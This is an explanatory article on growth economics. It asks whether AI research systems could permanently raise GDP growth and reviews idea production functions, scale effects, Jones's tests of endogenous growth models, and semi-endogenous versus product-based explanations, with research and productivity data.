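# Can AI-driven research produce a sustained acceleration in GDP growth? Evidence on growth rates and the scale effect

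## Growth rates, levels and the production of ideas

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) reports that US output per person has grown at a fairly stable 2% a year for the past 150 years. Growth models attribute this sustained growth to a flow of new ideas, which until recently only people could find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report signs that AI systems speed up research on AI itself. If AI systems did research across the whole economy, would the growth rate of gross domestic product rise, and for how long?

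Much of the difficulty is in telling whether an acceleration in growth will be sustained. An invention that makes everyone 50% richer over twenty years adds about two percentage points a year to growth while its effects spread, and nothing afterwards. In the tenth year, people could not tell whether the increase in growth was temporary or permanent.

### GDP, income per person and total factor productivity

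The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. This equals the output of firms and government minus what they use up in producing it. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which excludes changes in prices. GDP per person is GDP divided by the population. If the population grows by 1% and nothing else changes, GDP grows by about 1% but GDP per person does not grow, so it matters which measure a forecast uses.

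Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined capital and labour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of the two inputs combined. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) calls this multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that changes in capital and labour do not account for. Because TFP is a remainder, it reflects better management and measurement error as well as new technology. It is still the usual measure of technology, and economists write its level as A.

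These measures differed considerably in the United States in 2025. In the private nonfarm business sector, output grew by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.4%, so output per hour grew by 2.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.9 points of that to more capital per hour, 0.4 points to a more skilled workforce and the remaining 0.8 points to TFP growth (the parts don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding). A boom in building data centres could therefore raise output per hour for some years without any improvement in technology.

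Technology and income are more closely linked over long periods, because better technology leads to more capital. Higher TFP raises output, people save part of the extra output, and the savings fund machines and buildings that raise output again. Lucas calculated the size of this effect in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988). Once growth settles at a steady rate, output per person grows at the rate of technology growth divided by labour's share of national income. For the United States between 1909 and 1957, Lucas used growth of 2.7% a year in output and 1.3% in labour input, which leaves 1.4% per unit of labour. With a labour share of about 0.75, technology growth of 1.05% a year was enough to produce that 1.4%.

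Capital could not have done this alone. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why: as long as machines need workers to run them, each further machine per worker adds less than the one before, until growth per person fades to nothing. (Machines that could replace the workers would change that, which is one of the reasons economists take an interest in AI.)

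### Why many people can use one idea

Ideas avoid the problem because using one does not use it up. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, credits this insight to Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. Romer divided the inputs of an economy into objects, which are rival, and ideas, which are nonrival. An object is rival because while one person uses a machine or an hour of a doctor's time, nobody else can. One of Romer's favourite examples of an idea was oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and mineral salts that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each packet of salts treats one child, but people can use the recipe to treat any number of children at once.

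A firm can double its output of computers by building an identical factory and hiring equivalent workers. If A is the stock of ideas, X is all the rival inputs and F is the rule that turns inputs into output, then F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X). A does not change because both factories can use the same computer design. If the stock of ideas also improves, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

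In a workforce of a million, one more computer makes one worker more productive, but all million can use the first spreadsheet program once it is written. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person. More researchers find more ideas, and each idea can raise everyone's income even while the population grows.

In practice, patents restrict who may use an idea, and societies sometimes forget ideas, as happened with Roman concrete. Ideas also cross borders, so Jones warns against applying the theory to one country at a time. Singapore and Luxembourg, for example, grow partly on ideas discovered elsewhere. For the richest economies, the research effort that matters is closer to the world's total than to any one country's.

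### The idea production function

Most of the argument about AI and growth runs through one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new technology that arrives per unit of time. R is research effort, the quantity of research input from people or machines, adjusted for its quality. The constant δ only converts units.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the number of new ideas in a given year. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort produces only 41% more new ideas, because some of the additional researchers pursue ideas that others are about to find. λ can mathematically exceed 1, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work.

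The exponent β (beta) describes what existing ideas do to the search for new ones, and its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

When β is positive, ideas become harder to find: a fixed research effort yields ever smaller percentage improvements in technology. With β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain; with β = 2, it cuts the rate to a quarter. With β = 0, growth doesn't depend on the level of technology, and a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. With a negative β, growth would accelerate even with a constant number of researchers. Many papers write the last exponent of the original equation as φ (phi), which equals 1 − β. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help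 researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage gains from shrinking.

Both exponents matter for growth mainly through their ratio. On a balanced growth path, where output and technology each grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the second equation has to stay constant. R^λ must then rise exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged, this gives

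growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of R = r · growth rate of R

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a permanent 1% rise in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort over the same period, a shortcut that is exact only on a balanced growth path. Estimates of r vary widely across fields.

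Economists who apply this equation to AI make one tacit assumption about R, the research input. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of R by adding up the growth of human researchers, AI systems and the computing power used in experiments, each weighted by its share of research spending. They point out that this treats every kind of input as interacting with existing ideas in the same way. Data on human research can inform a forecast about machine research only if that is roughly true.

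The other concerns A, which can stand for the technology of a whole economy or of one narrow field, so a value of r from AI software cannot simply go into an equation for GDP. In the same paper, A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, it improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, while American TFP in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025.

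### Level effects, growth effects and explosive growth

A chart with a logarithmic vertical axis makes the possible outcomes easy to tell apart. Equal distances on that axis represent equal percentage changes, so a rise from 100 to 200 looks as tall as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Constant growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. US income per person since 1820 is nearly a straight line in Trammell and Korinek's chart.

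A level effect moves the economy from that line to a parallel one higher up. The path is steeper during the move and then returns to its old slope. Lucas, who set out the terms, gave saving as an example. A country that saves more ends up richer than one that saves less, but in the long run it grows no faster. Lucas also noted that even a big level effect can look modest from year to year. If an inefficiency that lowers output by 5% is removed over ten years, annual growth rises by half a percentage point during that decade.

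A single jump in research effort has only a level effect whenever β is positive, but growth can stay above its old rate for decades. For illustration, if λ = 1 and β = 2, so that r = 0.5, and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If research effort suddenly doubles, perhaps because many AI researchers are added, and then grows at 4% again, technology growth jumps to 4%. It then slows as ideas become harder to find, but is still 3% after ten years and 2.1% after almost sixty. Technology ends up 41% above the level it would otherwise have reached, and its growth returns to 2%.

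A growth effect permanently changes the growth rate, so the line on the logarithmic chart bends once and then runs straight at a steeper slope. In the example, this would require a lasting change in how fast research effort *grows*. If AI raised that rate from 4% to 8% a year and kept it there, technology growth would settle at 4% a year.

The growth rate itself could also keep rising, which would appear as a curve that bends upwards even on the logarithmic axis. This could happen because machines, unlike people, are a product of technology. Better technology could mean more and better machine researchers, and hence faster growth of R. Suppose technology starts growing at 2% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to the level of technology. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the one after that 6.25. The full series of doubling times adds up to 50 years, when the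 equation gives an infinite level of technology.

Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising so that the equations reach infinity in finite time. No real economy will produce an infinite amount of anything, so the model must have stopped being a good description by that date. In a milder version, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek describe an example in the 2025 revision of their review, in which robots double their numbers in one year, triple them in the next, and so on. Some authors use "explosive" more loosely, for any growth above a threshold such as 30% a year. An economy could in principle grow at a constant 30%, which would be a growth effect.

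We cannot tell from the beginning of a curve whether it shows explosive growth or a level effect. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which progress speeds up further progress for a while, then stalls because some component that AI does not improve limits the rest. On a chart, a spurt would first bend upwards like explosive growth, but could prove to be a level effect once it stalled.

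### What growth rates add up to over time

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that double-digit growth is near. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6%. At the usual 2%, income is about a third higher after 15 years.

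| Annual growth | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Income after 30 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.8 | 35 years |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 | 15 years |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 | 7.3 years |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 51 | 2,620 | 2.6 years |

These rates assume that faster growth begins at once. As Moll and Imas point out, if growth picks up gradually, it must be faster in the later years. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five of the 15 years, doubling income on schedule would require growth of 6.1% a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise would require nearly 25% a year.

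## Steady growth despite rising research effort

Romer, Grossman and Helpman, and Aghion and Howitt published the first models of research-driven growth between 1990 and 1992. They set λ to 1 and β to 0 in the idea production function, which makes the growth rate of technology equal to δ · R. Doubling the number of researchers would then permanently double the growth rate. Economists call this a strong scale effect, whereas under a weak scale effect more researchers raise only the level of income.

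The number of researchers in rich countries has multiplied since 1950, so economists can test this prediction against historical data. Jones (1995) did so in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, and also tested an older group of models in which investment drives growth. Investment and research effort had both risen, but growth had not.

### The logic of the test

Both groups of models belong to endogenous growth theory, which explains long-run growth by people's choices, such as how much to save, study or spend on research. In Solow's older model, these choices have only level effects, and long-run growth depends on technical progress that the model does not explain. Grossman and Helpman's survey of endogenous models listed at least ten variables that could change growth permanently, including investment, education, trade and property rights.

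If a permanent rise in one of these variables permanently raises growth, decades of increases in that variable should have made growth rise too. If growth has stayed flat, either the theory is wrong about that variable or something else with a permanent effect has lowered growth by the same amount over the same period. Jones thought such a coincidence would be close to miraculous, especially because many of these variables had moved in the direction that should raise growth. For example, adult Americans had an average of 9.3 years of education in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986, and many rich countries had become more open to trade.

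The test does not require estimating how strongly any variable affects growth. Its weakness is that the effects of different variables may have offset one another, which Jones thought unlikely but could not rule out.

### American growth from 1880 to 1987

Jones first had to show that the growth rate had been steady. He imagined an economist in 1929 drawing a straight line through the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extending it to 1987. The line overestimates actual income in 1987 by only about 5%. Income per person grew by 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75% a year from 1929 to 1987. It grew by 1.91% a year from 1950 to 1987, which excludes the Depression and the Second World War.

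Statistical tests also showed no significant upward trend in growth and no significant shift in its average at any date between 1896 and 1970. When growth was unusually fast or slow, only about a quarter of the deviation from the average carried over into the next year.

These tests are not very precise because growth varies so much from year to year. Jones estimated that average growth differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. That range could easily include a modest lasting effect of education or trade, but the research models predict a much larger change in growth.

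### Investment and research effort

The older models are called AK models because output equals a constant, A, multiplied by the capital stock, K. They assume no diminishing returns to capital, so a country that permanently invests a larger share of its GDP grows permanently faster. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in machinery and other equipment rose from 4–5% of GDP to more than 7% in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Japan it rose from 3.4% to 9.8%, but growth in all five countries, if anything, fell.

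Jones also estimated the effects of higher investment in 15 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. When a country permanently raised investment by 1% of GDP, it grew faster for about six years and ended up with output about 1.1% higher. Even with generous assumptions, Jones found no effect on growth beyond eight to ten years, so this is a level effect, as in Solow's model.

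McGrattan (1998), in *A Defense of AK Growth Models*, objected that the postwar decades are too short to test a theory of long-run growth. In data going back to the 19th century, periods of high investment roughly coincided with periods of high growth, as AK models predict. The objection about the length of the data is fair, but growth could be causing the investment, since faster technical progress makes investment more profitable. McGrattan did not defend the research models.

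Jones had a much stronger case against the research models, because research effort had grown far more than investment. The number of scientists and engineers working in research and development (R&D) rose from less than 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s in the United States, and from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987 in Japan. Jones's charts show strong upward trends in France and Germany too. Real spending on R&D followed a very similar path, so the rise did not come just from calling more people researchers.

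According to the models, a fivefold rise in American researchers should have made technology grow five times as fast. If growth was 2% a year in 1950, it should have reached 10% by the late 1980s, a change too large for imprecise tests to miss. But TFP growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. Jones found either no long-run relationship or a negative one between the number of researchers and TFP growth, whether or not he allowed for a delay.

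Research effort has already risen severalfold without a lasting rise in growth, so adding many machine researchers would not guarantee one.

### Postwar growth in Europe and Japan

Growth in several other rich countries did rise after the Second World War. Jones compared average growth in 1900–1929 and 1950–1987 in 14 countries besides the United States and found that it was higher in the later period in all of them. The increase was 4.0 percentage points in Japan, 3.0 in Austria, 2.2 in both Germany and Italy, 1.8 in Australia and 1.6 in the United Kingdom. In the other eight countries, the increase was not statistically significant.

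These increases are consistent with the research models, but the slowdown that followed is not, because the number of researchers kept rising. Between 1950 and 1988, the growth rate fell by about 1.8 percentage points per decade in Japan, 1.5 in Germany and roughly 1 in Austria, Italy and France.

Jones attributed the increases to recovery from the war. Of the six countries with a significant increase, all but Australia had suffered severely. Factories and machines were so scarce that each new one added a lot to output, and the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, helped pay for them. As countries rebuilt their capital, each further machine added less and growth slowed. In Japan, growth fluctuated around a constant average until the war, jumped after it and then declined slowly over the following decades, as one would expect from a recovery.

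Jones's American figures suggest that most of Japan's boom was catch-up, though he did not calculate a share. If the world had been discovering ideas faster, growth should have risen in the United States as well, but it barely changed there. Most of Japan's extra four percentage points of growth therefore probably came from something particular to Japan, including high investment. Total investment rose from 16% of Japanese GDP in the early 1950s to 36.5% in the early 1970s. Jones estimates that investing an additional 1% of GDP raises output by about 1.1%, so this increase would have added roughly one percentage point a year to growth over those two decades. The rest could have come from rebuilding or from adopting techniques that American firms already used, but the comparison with the United States cannot separate the two.

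### Research effort and productivity since the 1980s

Research effort has continued to grow since Jones wrote. The table below covers the four countries whose researchers he counted. The figures for the United States, Japan and Germany are OECD data published by the German research ministry (BMFTR) in *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*. For France, the 2007 figure comes from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Human resources in research and development* and the 2021 figure from Campus France, a public agency. In all the figures, part-time researchers count as fractions of full-time ones.

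The earlier R&D shares come from *International R&D expenditures and R&D as percentage of gross domestic product* (2006), a table in the US Science and Engineering Indicators. The later shares come from NCUB's *UK R&D spending rises to £79.4bn in 2024 but recovery remains fragile*, which quotes OECD data, except for France's, which comes from Business France's *Research and innovation* (2024).

| Country | Researchers, earlier year | Researchers, later year | Ratio | R&D share of GDP, 2002 | R&D share of GDP, recent |
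|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 769,000 (1991) | 1,682,000 (2022) | 2.2 | 2.66% | 3.4% |
| Japan | 491,000 (1991) | 706,000 (2022) | 1.4 | 3.12% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 242,000 (1991) | 486,000 (2022) | 2.0 | 2.53% | 3.1% |
| France | 222,000 (2007) | 334,000 (2021) | 1.5 | 2.26% | 2.18% (2022) |

The United States, Japan and Germany together had 1.5 million researchers in 1991 and almost 2.9 million in 2022. South Korea had 100,000 in 1995 and 489,000 in 2022. These counts are imprecise because Japan has changed how it counts university researchers several times and the American figures before 2022 are OECD estimates. The series also start below the total that Jones reported for the late 1980s, so one cannot simply join them to his. These problems are too small to explain why the number of researchers roughly doubled.

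Researchers have also become a larger part of the workforce. Their share of employment in the average OECD country rose from 0.8% in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024 (OECD, June 2026). R&D spending has risen more slowly as a share of GDP, from 2.26% across the OECD in 2002 to 2.7% in 2020, and the share was the same in 2024 (OECD, March 2026). Even at a constant share, R&D spending rises as GDP grows, and it rose by 2.6% in real terms in both 2023 and 2024.

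Productivity growth has slowed over the same period. The OECD calculated that output per hour in the median OECD country grew about 2% a year in 2001–2007 and 1.0% a year in 2008–2019. It grew 0.8% a year in 2020–2024, but the pandemic distorted that figure. If growth had continued at its pre-2007 pace, output per hour in the major OECD economies would have been 10–12% higher in 2024. The OECD's *Productivity patterns across industries* reports that TFP growth has also trended downwards since the 2000s.

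Catch-up can't explain the recent slowdown in Europe and Japan, because they have been falling behind the United States. Output per hour in the European Union fell from roughly 90% of the American level in 2000 to 75% in 2024, and in Japan from 73% to 62%. Catch-up still happens elsewhere. South Korea's output per hour nearly quadrupled between 1995 and 2024, and Poland's rose more than two and a half times.

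Growth has been roughly flat in the United States over the very long run and has fallen in most other rich countries. The American record fits a straight line because it averages over decades with quite different growth rates. Across the OECD, productivity growth had halved well before generative AI came into wide use. The early research models predicted a persistent rise in growth, which has not happened in either case.

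### Lasting effects of government policy

Some economists argued that governments routinely produce the kind of offset that Jones thought would be miraculous. In *Testing the Endogenous Growth Model*, Bleaney, Gemmell and Kneller (2000) used data from 22 OECD countries from 1970 to 1995 to test a model by Barro. In this model, productive government spending, such as on transport and education, permanently raises growth, while distortionary taxes, such as those on income, permanently lower it by discouraging investment.

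Any change in a government's budget must be offset by another, which makes such effects hard to measure. If a government uses an income tax to build roads, the roads may raise growth while the tax lowers it, and a study of the roads alone will find little effect. Bleaney and colleagues therefore estimated the growth effects of changes financed from parts of the budget that should not affect growth, such as consumption taxes and social security spending.

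They found large effects. In data averaged over five years, raising productive spending by 1% of GDP increased annual growth by 0.30 percentage points, and an equal rise in distortionary taxes lowered it by 0.46. With annual data and effects spread over eight years, both effects were about 0.4 points. Because OECD governments raised spending and taxes together, the effects could have cancelled out and left growth flat.

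Hartwig reports in *A panel Granger-causality test of endogenous vs. exogenous growth* that Kocherlakota and Yi reached a similar conclusion from long American and British series, but had conceded in an earlier paper that their regressions might be picking up temporary effects. The same doubt applies to the Nottingham study by Bleaney and colleagues. An effect that lasts eight years may still be temporary, since a level effect can keep growth above its old rate for longer than that.

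Hartwig also questioned how robust the Nottingham results are. Bleaney and colleagues wrote that their estimates hardly changed when they added the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, but according to Hartwig, a table in the published version shows that the effect of productive spending switched from significantly positive to significantly negative.

Later work has made the permanent effects of fiscal policy on growth look less important. *The Timing and Persistence of Fiscal Policy Impacts on Growth* (Gemmell, Kneller and Sanz, 2011) found that the supposed long-run effects usually arrive quickly. These effects could persist in principle, but governments change their policies so often that lasting changes in growth are rare. Using OECD data for 1990–2013, Arin, Braunfels and Doppelhofer (2017) again found that productive spending raised growth and higher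 top corporate tax rates lowered it. They found no robust effect of any income tax variable, and most of the effects appeared after two years.

Even if the Nottingham estimates are right, they don't reconcile the early research models with steady growth. The estimates imply that raising distortionary taxes by 1% of GDP lowers growth by 0.4 percentage points. To offset a rise in growth from 2% to 10%, governments would have had to raise these taxes by about 20% of GDP and spend none of the money productively. Such taxes averaged only 18.8% of GDP in the study, so they would have had to roughly double. Offsetting another fivefold rise in research effort would require raising them by a further 100% of GDP.

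Hartwig's own test used data from 20 OECD countries for 1970–2005. He tested whether past investment helps predict growth after accounting for past growth and current investment, which economists call Granger causality. Past investment in buildings and machines did not help predict growth, but public spending on education did. In one of his main estimates, a country whose education spending per person grew one percentage point faster had GDP growth about 0.07 points higher in the next five years and 0.06 points higher in the five years after that.

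This is some evidence that education affects growth for a decade. The evidence is weaker without South Korea, where the relationship was exceptionally strong. When South Korea is excluded, the two effects are no longer jointly significant, although the later one remains weakly significant. A decade is also too short to distinguish a growth effect from a slow level effect. In addition, the long rise in American schooling before 1986 did not make growth accelerate. Hartwig did not test research effort, so his result doesn't contradict Jones on the strong scale effect.

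### Mismeasured output and shared ideas

Official statistics may miss part of the benefit of new technology. But if they missed the same amount of growth every year, measured growth would be too low and its trend would still be correct. To hide the acceleration that the research models predict, the error would have to keep growing. If true growth was 10% a year and statisticians recorded 2%, actual income after ten years would be more than twice recorded income.

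Mismeasurement could more easily account for the recent slowdown, which is only about one percentage point. Economists still disagree about what caused it, but the OECD reports broad agreement that it is not merely a statistical artefact. GDP figures can also overstate output. Multinational companies book so much income in Ireland that a measure of national income adjusted for this was only 57% of Irish GDP in 2024.

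Testing each country separately could also mislead, because ideas cross borders. Jones accepted this but replied that the number of researchers had risen in all four countries, so any combined total had risen too. Including China strengthens his reply. According to Campus France, China had 2.4 million researchers by 2021, compared with 1.6 million in the United States. The OECD reports that Chinese R&D spending, at market exchange rates, rose from 8% of the American level in 2004 to about 50% in 2024. Some of this research probably adapts existing technology rather than producing ideas new to the world, but global research effort is unlikely to have stayed flat.

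### What growth would have been without the extra research

Growth might have fallen if rich countries had not kept adding researchers. The time series cannot rule this out, because they only show growth with the additional researchers. This is another version of the offset, in which more research raised growth while something else lowered it.

Jones considered whether productivity has a constant tendency to decline for unexplained reasons, but rejected this as ad hoc. He preferred to make β positive in the idea production function, so that growth stays steady because the number of researchers keeps rising. If this is right, the additional research helped sustain growth, but the strong scale effect is still wrong.

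The records of Japan and South Korea don't show how fast technology would have advanced if the whole world had stopped adding researchers. Japan had only 4% more researchers in 2022 than in 2005, and its productivity has slipped relative to America's, but it could keep using ideas from abroad. South Korea increased its number of researchers almost fivefold and grew quickly, but it started far behind and could adopt existing techniques.

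## Why more research did not mean faster growth

Economists have revised the early models in two main ways since 1995. Jones and others assume that ideas become harder to find, so it takes more and more researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate. Young and others assume that a growing economy spreads its researchers over a growing number of products. Both explanations fit steady growth alongside rising research effort. If Jones is right, adding a large number of machine researchers would make people richer but growth would eventually return to its old rate, whereas growth could stay higher for good if Young is right.

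### Growth in proportion to research effort

Romer, Grossman and Helpman, and Aghion and Howitt all set β to 0. The reason in Aghion and Howitt's model, as Ha and Howitt (2006) explain in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, is that each innovation improves a product by the same percentage, however good it already is. A team that makes computers 10% faster this year can make them 10% faster again next year without hiring more people.

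If a share s of the workforce L does research, then R = s·L and the models' equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ · s · L

A subsidy that permanently raises s therefore permanently raises growth, which made the models interesting for policy. But a larger workforce also permanently raises growth. This is the strong scale effect, which the historical record contradicts. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that with a growing population the growth rate itself grows exponentially, even if the share of researchers never changes. If technology grows by 2% a year today and the workforce grows by 1% a year, technology would grow by 5.4% a year a century from now.

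### Ideas that become harder to find

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones modified Romer's model so that long-run growth no longer depends on the number of researchers. Kortum and Segerstrom later published models with the same property. In these models, β is positive.

On a balanced growth path, technology then grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. To see why growth settles there, write g_A for the growth rate of technology, δ · R^λ · A^(−β), and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. Taking the logarithm of g_A and differentiating with respect to time gives

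growth rate of g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

If g_A is higher than (λ/β) · g_R, which equals r · g_R, the right-hand side is negative and technology growth slows down. If g_A is lower, growth speeds up. So when research effort grows at a constant rate, technology growth moves towards r · g_R, regardless of how large that effort is. The amount of research effort still has a weak scale effect, because the level of technology on the balanced growth path is proportional to R^r. Doubling research effort therefore eventually multiplies technology by 2^r.

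The number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. So in the long run, g_R equals the population growth rate, n, and technology grows at r · n. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because people's research produces the growth, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which most of these models take as given. Research subsidies make people richer without changing the long-run growth rate.

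If the population stops growing, the number of researchers eventually stops growing too, and the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. Technology keeps improving, but by smaller and smaller percentages. For example, suppose β = 2 and technology is growing by 2% a year when research effort levels off. Growth would fall to 1% a year after 25 years and 0.5% after 75.

Many growth theorists disliked these conclusions because endogenous growth theory was meant to show how policy could affect long-run growth, and in Jones's model policy typically could not.

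### Research spread over more products

In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) showed how to remove the strong scale effect while keeping β at 0. Peretto, Dinopoulos and Thompson, and Howitt developed similar models, which economists often call Schumpeterian. In these models, more firms find it worthwhile to launch new products when the economy is larger, and each product needs its own researchers. If an economy with 1,000 researchers and 100 products doubles its population, it has 2,000 researchers and 200 products, which is still ten researchers per product. Each product improves as fast as before, so average growth doesn't change.

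If Q is the number of products, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ · (R/Q)^λ

In the simplest version, Q is proportional to the workforce, so R/Q is proportional to s, the share of workers who do research. A constant share sustains constant growth, even if the population has stopped growing. A permanent rise in the share raises the growth rate permanently, so research policy can affect long-run growth, which it cannot do in Jones's model.

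These models still have a weak scale effect, although several of the papers have "without scale effects" in their titles. A larger population has more products to choose from, which benefits consumers. Income per person is therefore higher in a larger population, as Jones shows, and population growth adds to income growth.

AI's effect on growth depends on what determines the number of products. If that number follows the human population, machine researchers would raise research per product (R/Q) and so permanently raise the growth rate. If machines also led firms to launch proportionally more products, R/Q and the growth rate would stay the same.

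Ha and Howitt also consider a version in which the number of products rises with the size of the economy, so that growth depends on R&D spending as a share of GDP. Raising the American share tenfold would take a third of GDP, and no country's share can exceed 100%. AI could still raise growth in this version by making each dollar of research more productive, which would raise δ.

### Growth from rising education and research intensity

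In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) used a model with a positive β to estimate how much of American growth depended on the additional researchers. He distinguished a balanced growth path from what he called a constant growth path. Growth is steady on both, but only the balanced path can continue forever.

Suppose the share of workers who do research rises by the same percentage every year. Each increase raises the level of GDP without changing its long-run growth rate, but a regular series of these increases looks just like a constant growth rate. The share cannot exceed 100%, so the increases must eventually end, and growth then declines to its long-run rate.

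This is roughly what Jones found in the data for 1950–1993. The number of researchers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom grew by 4.8% a year. Total employment in these countries grew by only 1.2% a year, and the remaining 3.6 percentage points came from a rising share of workers in research. Meanwhile, the average schooling of American adults rose by about four years. Based on studies of wages, Jones assumed that each additional year makes a worker 7% more productive.

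American output per hour grew by 2% a year over the period, which Jones divided up as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising share of workers in research (five countries) | 0.97 |
| Rising education in the United States | 0.63 |
| Growing workforce (five countries) | 0.32 |
| Capital and movement of workers into research | 0.08 |
| Total | 2.00 |

About 80% of growth came from rising education and research intensity, neither of which can rise forever. Only the 0.32 points from workforce growth could continue indefinitely, and only if the workforce kept growing by 1.2% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports that Jones later found a similar figure of 0.3 points for the past 75 years.

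The contribution of research in this table is less certain than that of education, because Jones did not measure it independently. He chose the value of r that made the parts add up to 2%, which was 0.27 with technology measured by its effect on output per worker. In a separate exercise, he used values from 0.05 to 0.33, based on the trends in productivity and research effort, and the contribution of the growing workforce ranged from 0.06 to 0.40 percentage points. The main conclusion holds up fairly well, because education and research intensity would still account for at least 60% of growth even if a quarter came from something outside the model.

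Jones also calculated what would happen if the share of workers in research stopped rising. With r = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, technology growth would halve in about 26 years. If the share had levelled off in 1950, technology would have kept growing but would have been 17–32% below its trend after fifty years, depending on λ.

Growth need not slow down soon. By the official count, fewer than 1% of workers did research in 1993, so the share could rise much further. One temporary source of growth can also replace another. In the 19th century, American growth depended heavily on a rising ratio of capital to output. When the ratio stopped rising, education and research replaced it as sources of growth, and growth did not fall. Machine researchers could be the next such source, and like the earlier ones they could keep growth steady without accelerating it.

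### Tests of the two explanations

If ideas become harder to find, steady growth requires research effort to keep growing. If research spreads over more products, steady growth requires only that a constant share of resources go to research. Ha and Howitt used this difference to test the two explanations against American data for 1950–2000.

TFP growth averaged 1.4% a year and had no clear trend. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP every year from 1957 to 2000, also without a significant trend, as the product-based models require. But the growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds. If Jones is right, this should eventually have slowed technology growth, but technology growth fell until about 1975 and then rose again.

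Ha and Howitt also tested whether productivity and research effort are cointegrated, meaning that they stay close to a fixed relationship with each other as both trend upwards. Jones's theory implies that they are, but Ha and Howitt found no evidence of it. They then fitted both models to the data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000. The errors of Jones's model were almost twice as large on average, because it kept predicting a slowdown that had not occurred by then. Over the whole period, however, neither model fitted the data much better than a straight line.

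The results depend on how one measures research. R&D spending was a roughly constant share of GDP, but the share of workers in research rose significantly, which the product-based models cannot easily explain. Spending also rises steadily as a share of GDP if one excludes defence and space research, which boomed in the 1950s and 1960s. Ha and Howitt argue against excluding it, because much of the modern computer and aircraft industries came from military research, but they report that the product-based model still forecasts better even when it is excluded.

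Their data end in 2000, and later evidence seems to fit their theory less well. The share of GDP that OECD countries spend on R&D has risen by about a fifth since 2002. With λ = 1, their theory implies that technology growth should also have risen by a fifth, but productivity growth halved. The slowdown predicted by Jones's model did happen, though later than the model predicted, and the financial crisis and other causes may also have contributed to it.

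Studies of other countries at first supported the product-based models. Madsen (2007), in *Semi-Endogenous versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, tested both explanations on about a century of data from OECD countries and found evidence for the product-based models and against Jones's. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 such studies, including Madsen's and Ha and Howitt's. He found much support for the product-based models but serious weaknesses in the studies' methods.

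A constant research share does not distinguish between the explanations, because the share is also constant in Jones's model on a balanced growth path. To reject Jones's model, a study must also show that productivity and research effort are not cointegrated. Poor data can easily hide cointegration, and several studies, including Ha and Howitt's, interpolated to fill long gaps in the numbers of researchers.

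The tests can also mistake a trending series for a stable one. The share of American workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. When Herzer applied a standard test, it classified the share as stable with one lag, which allows for only the previous year's change, but not with four lags.

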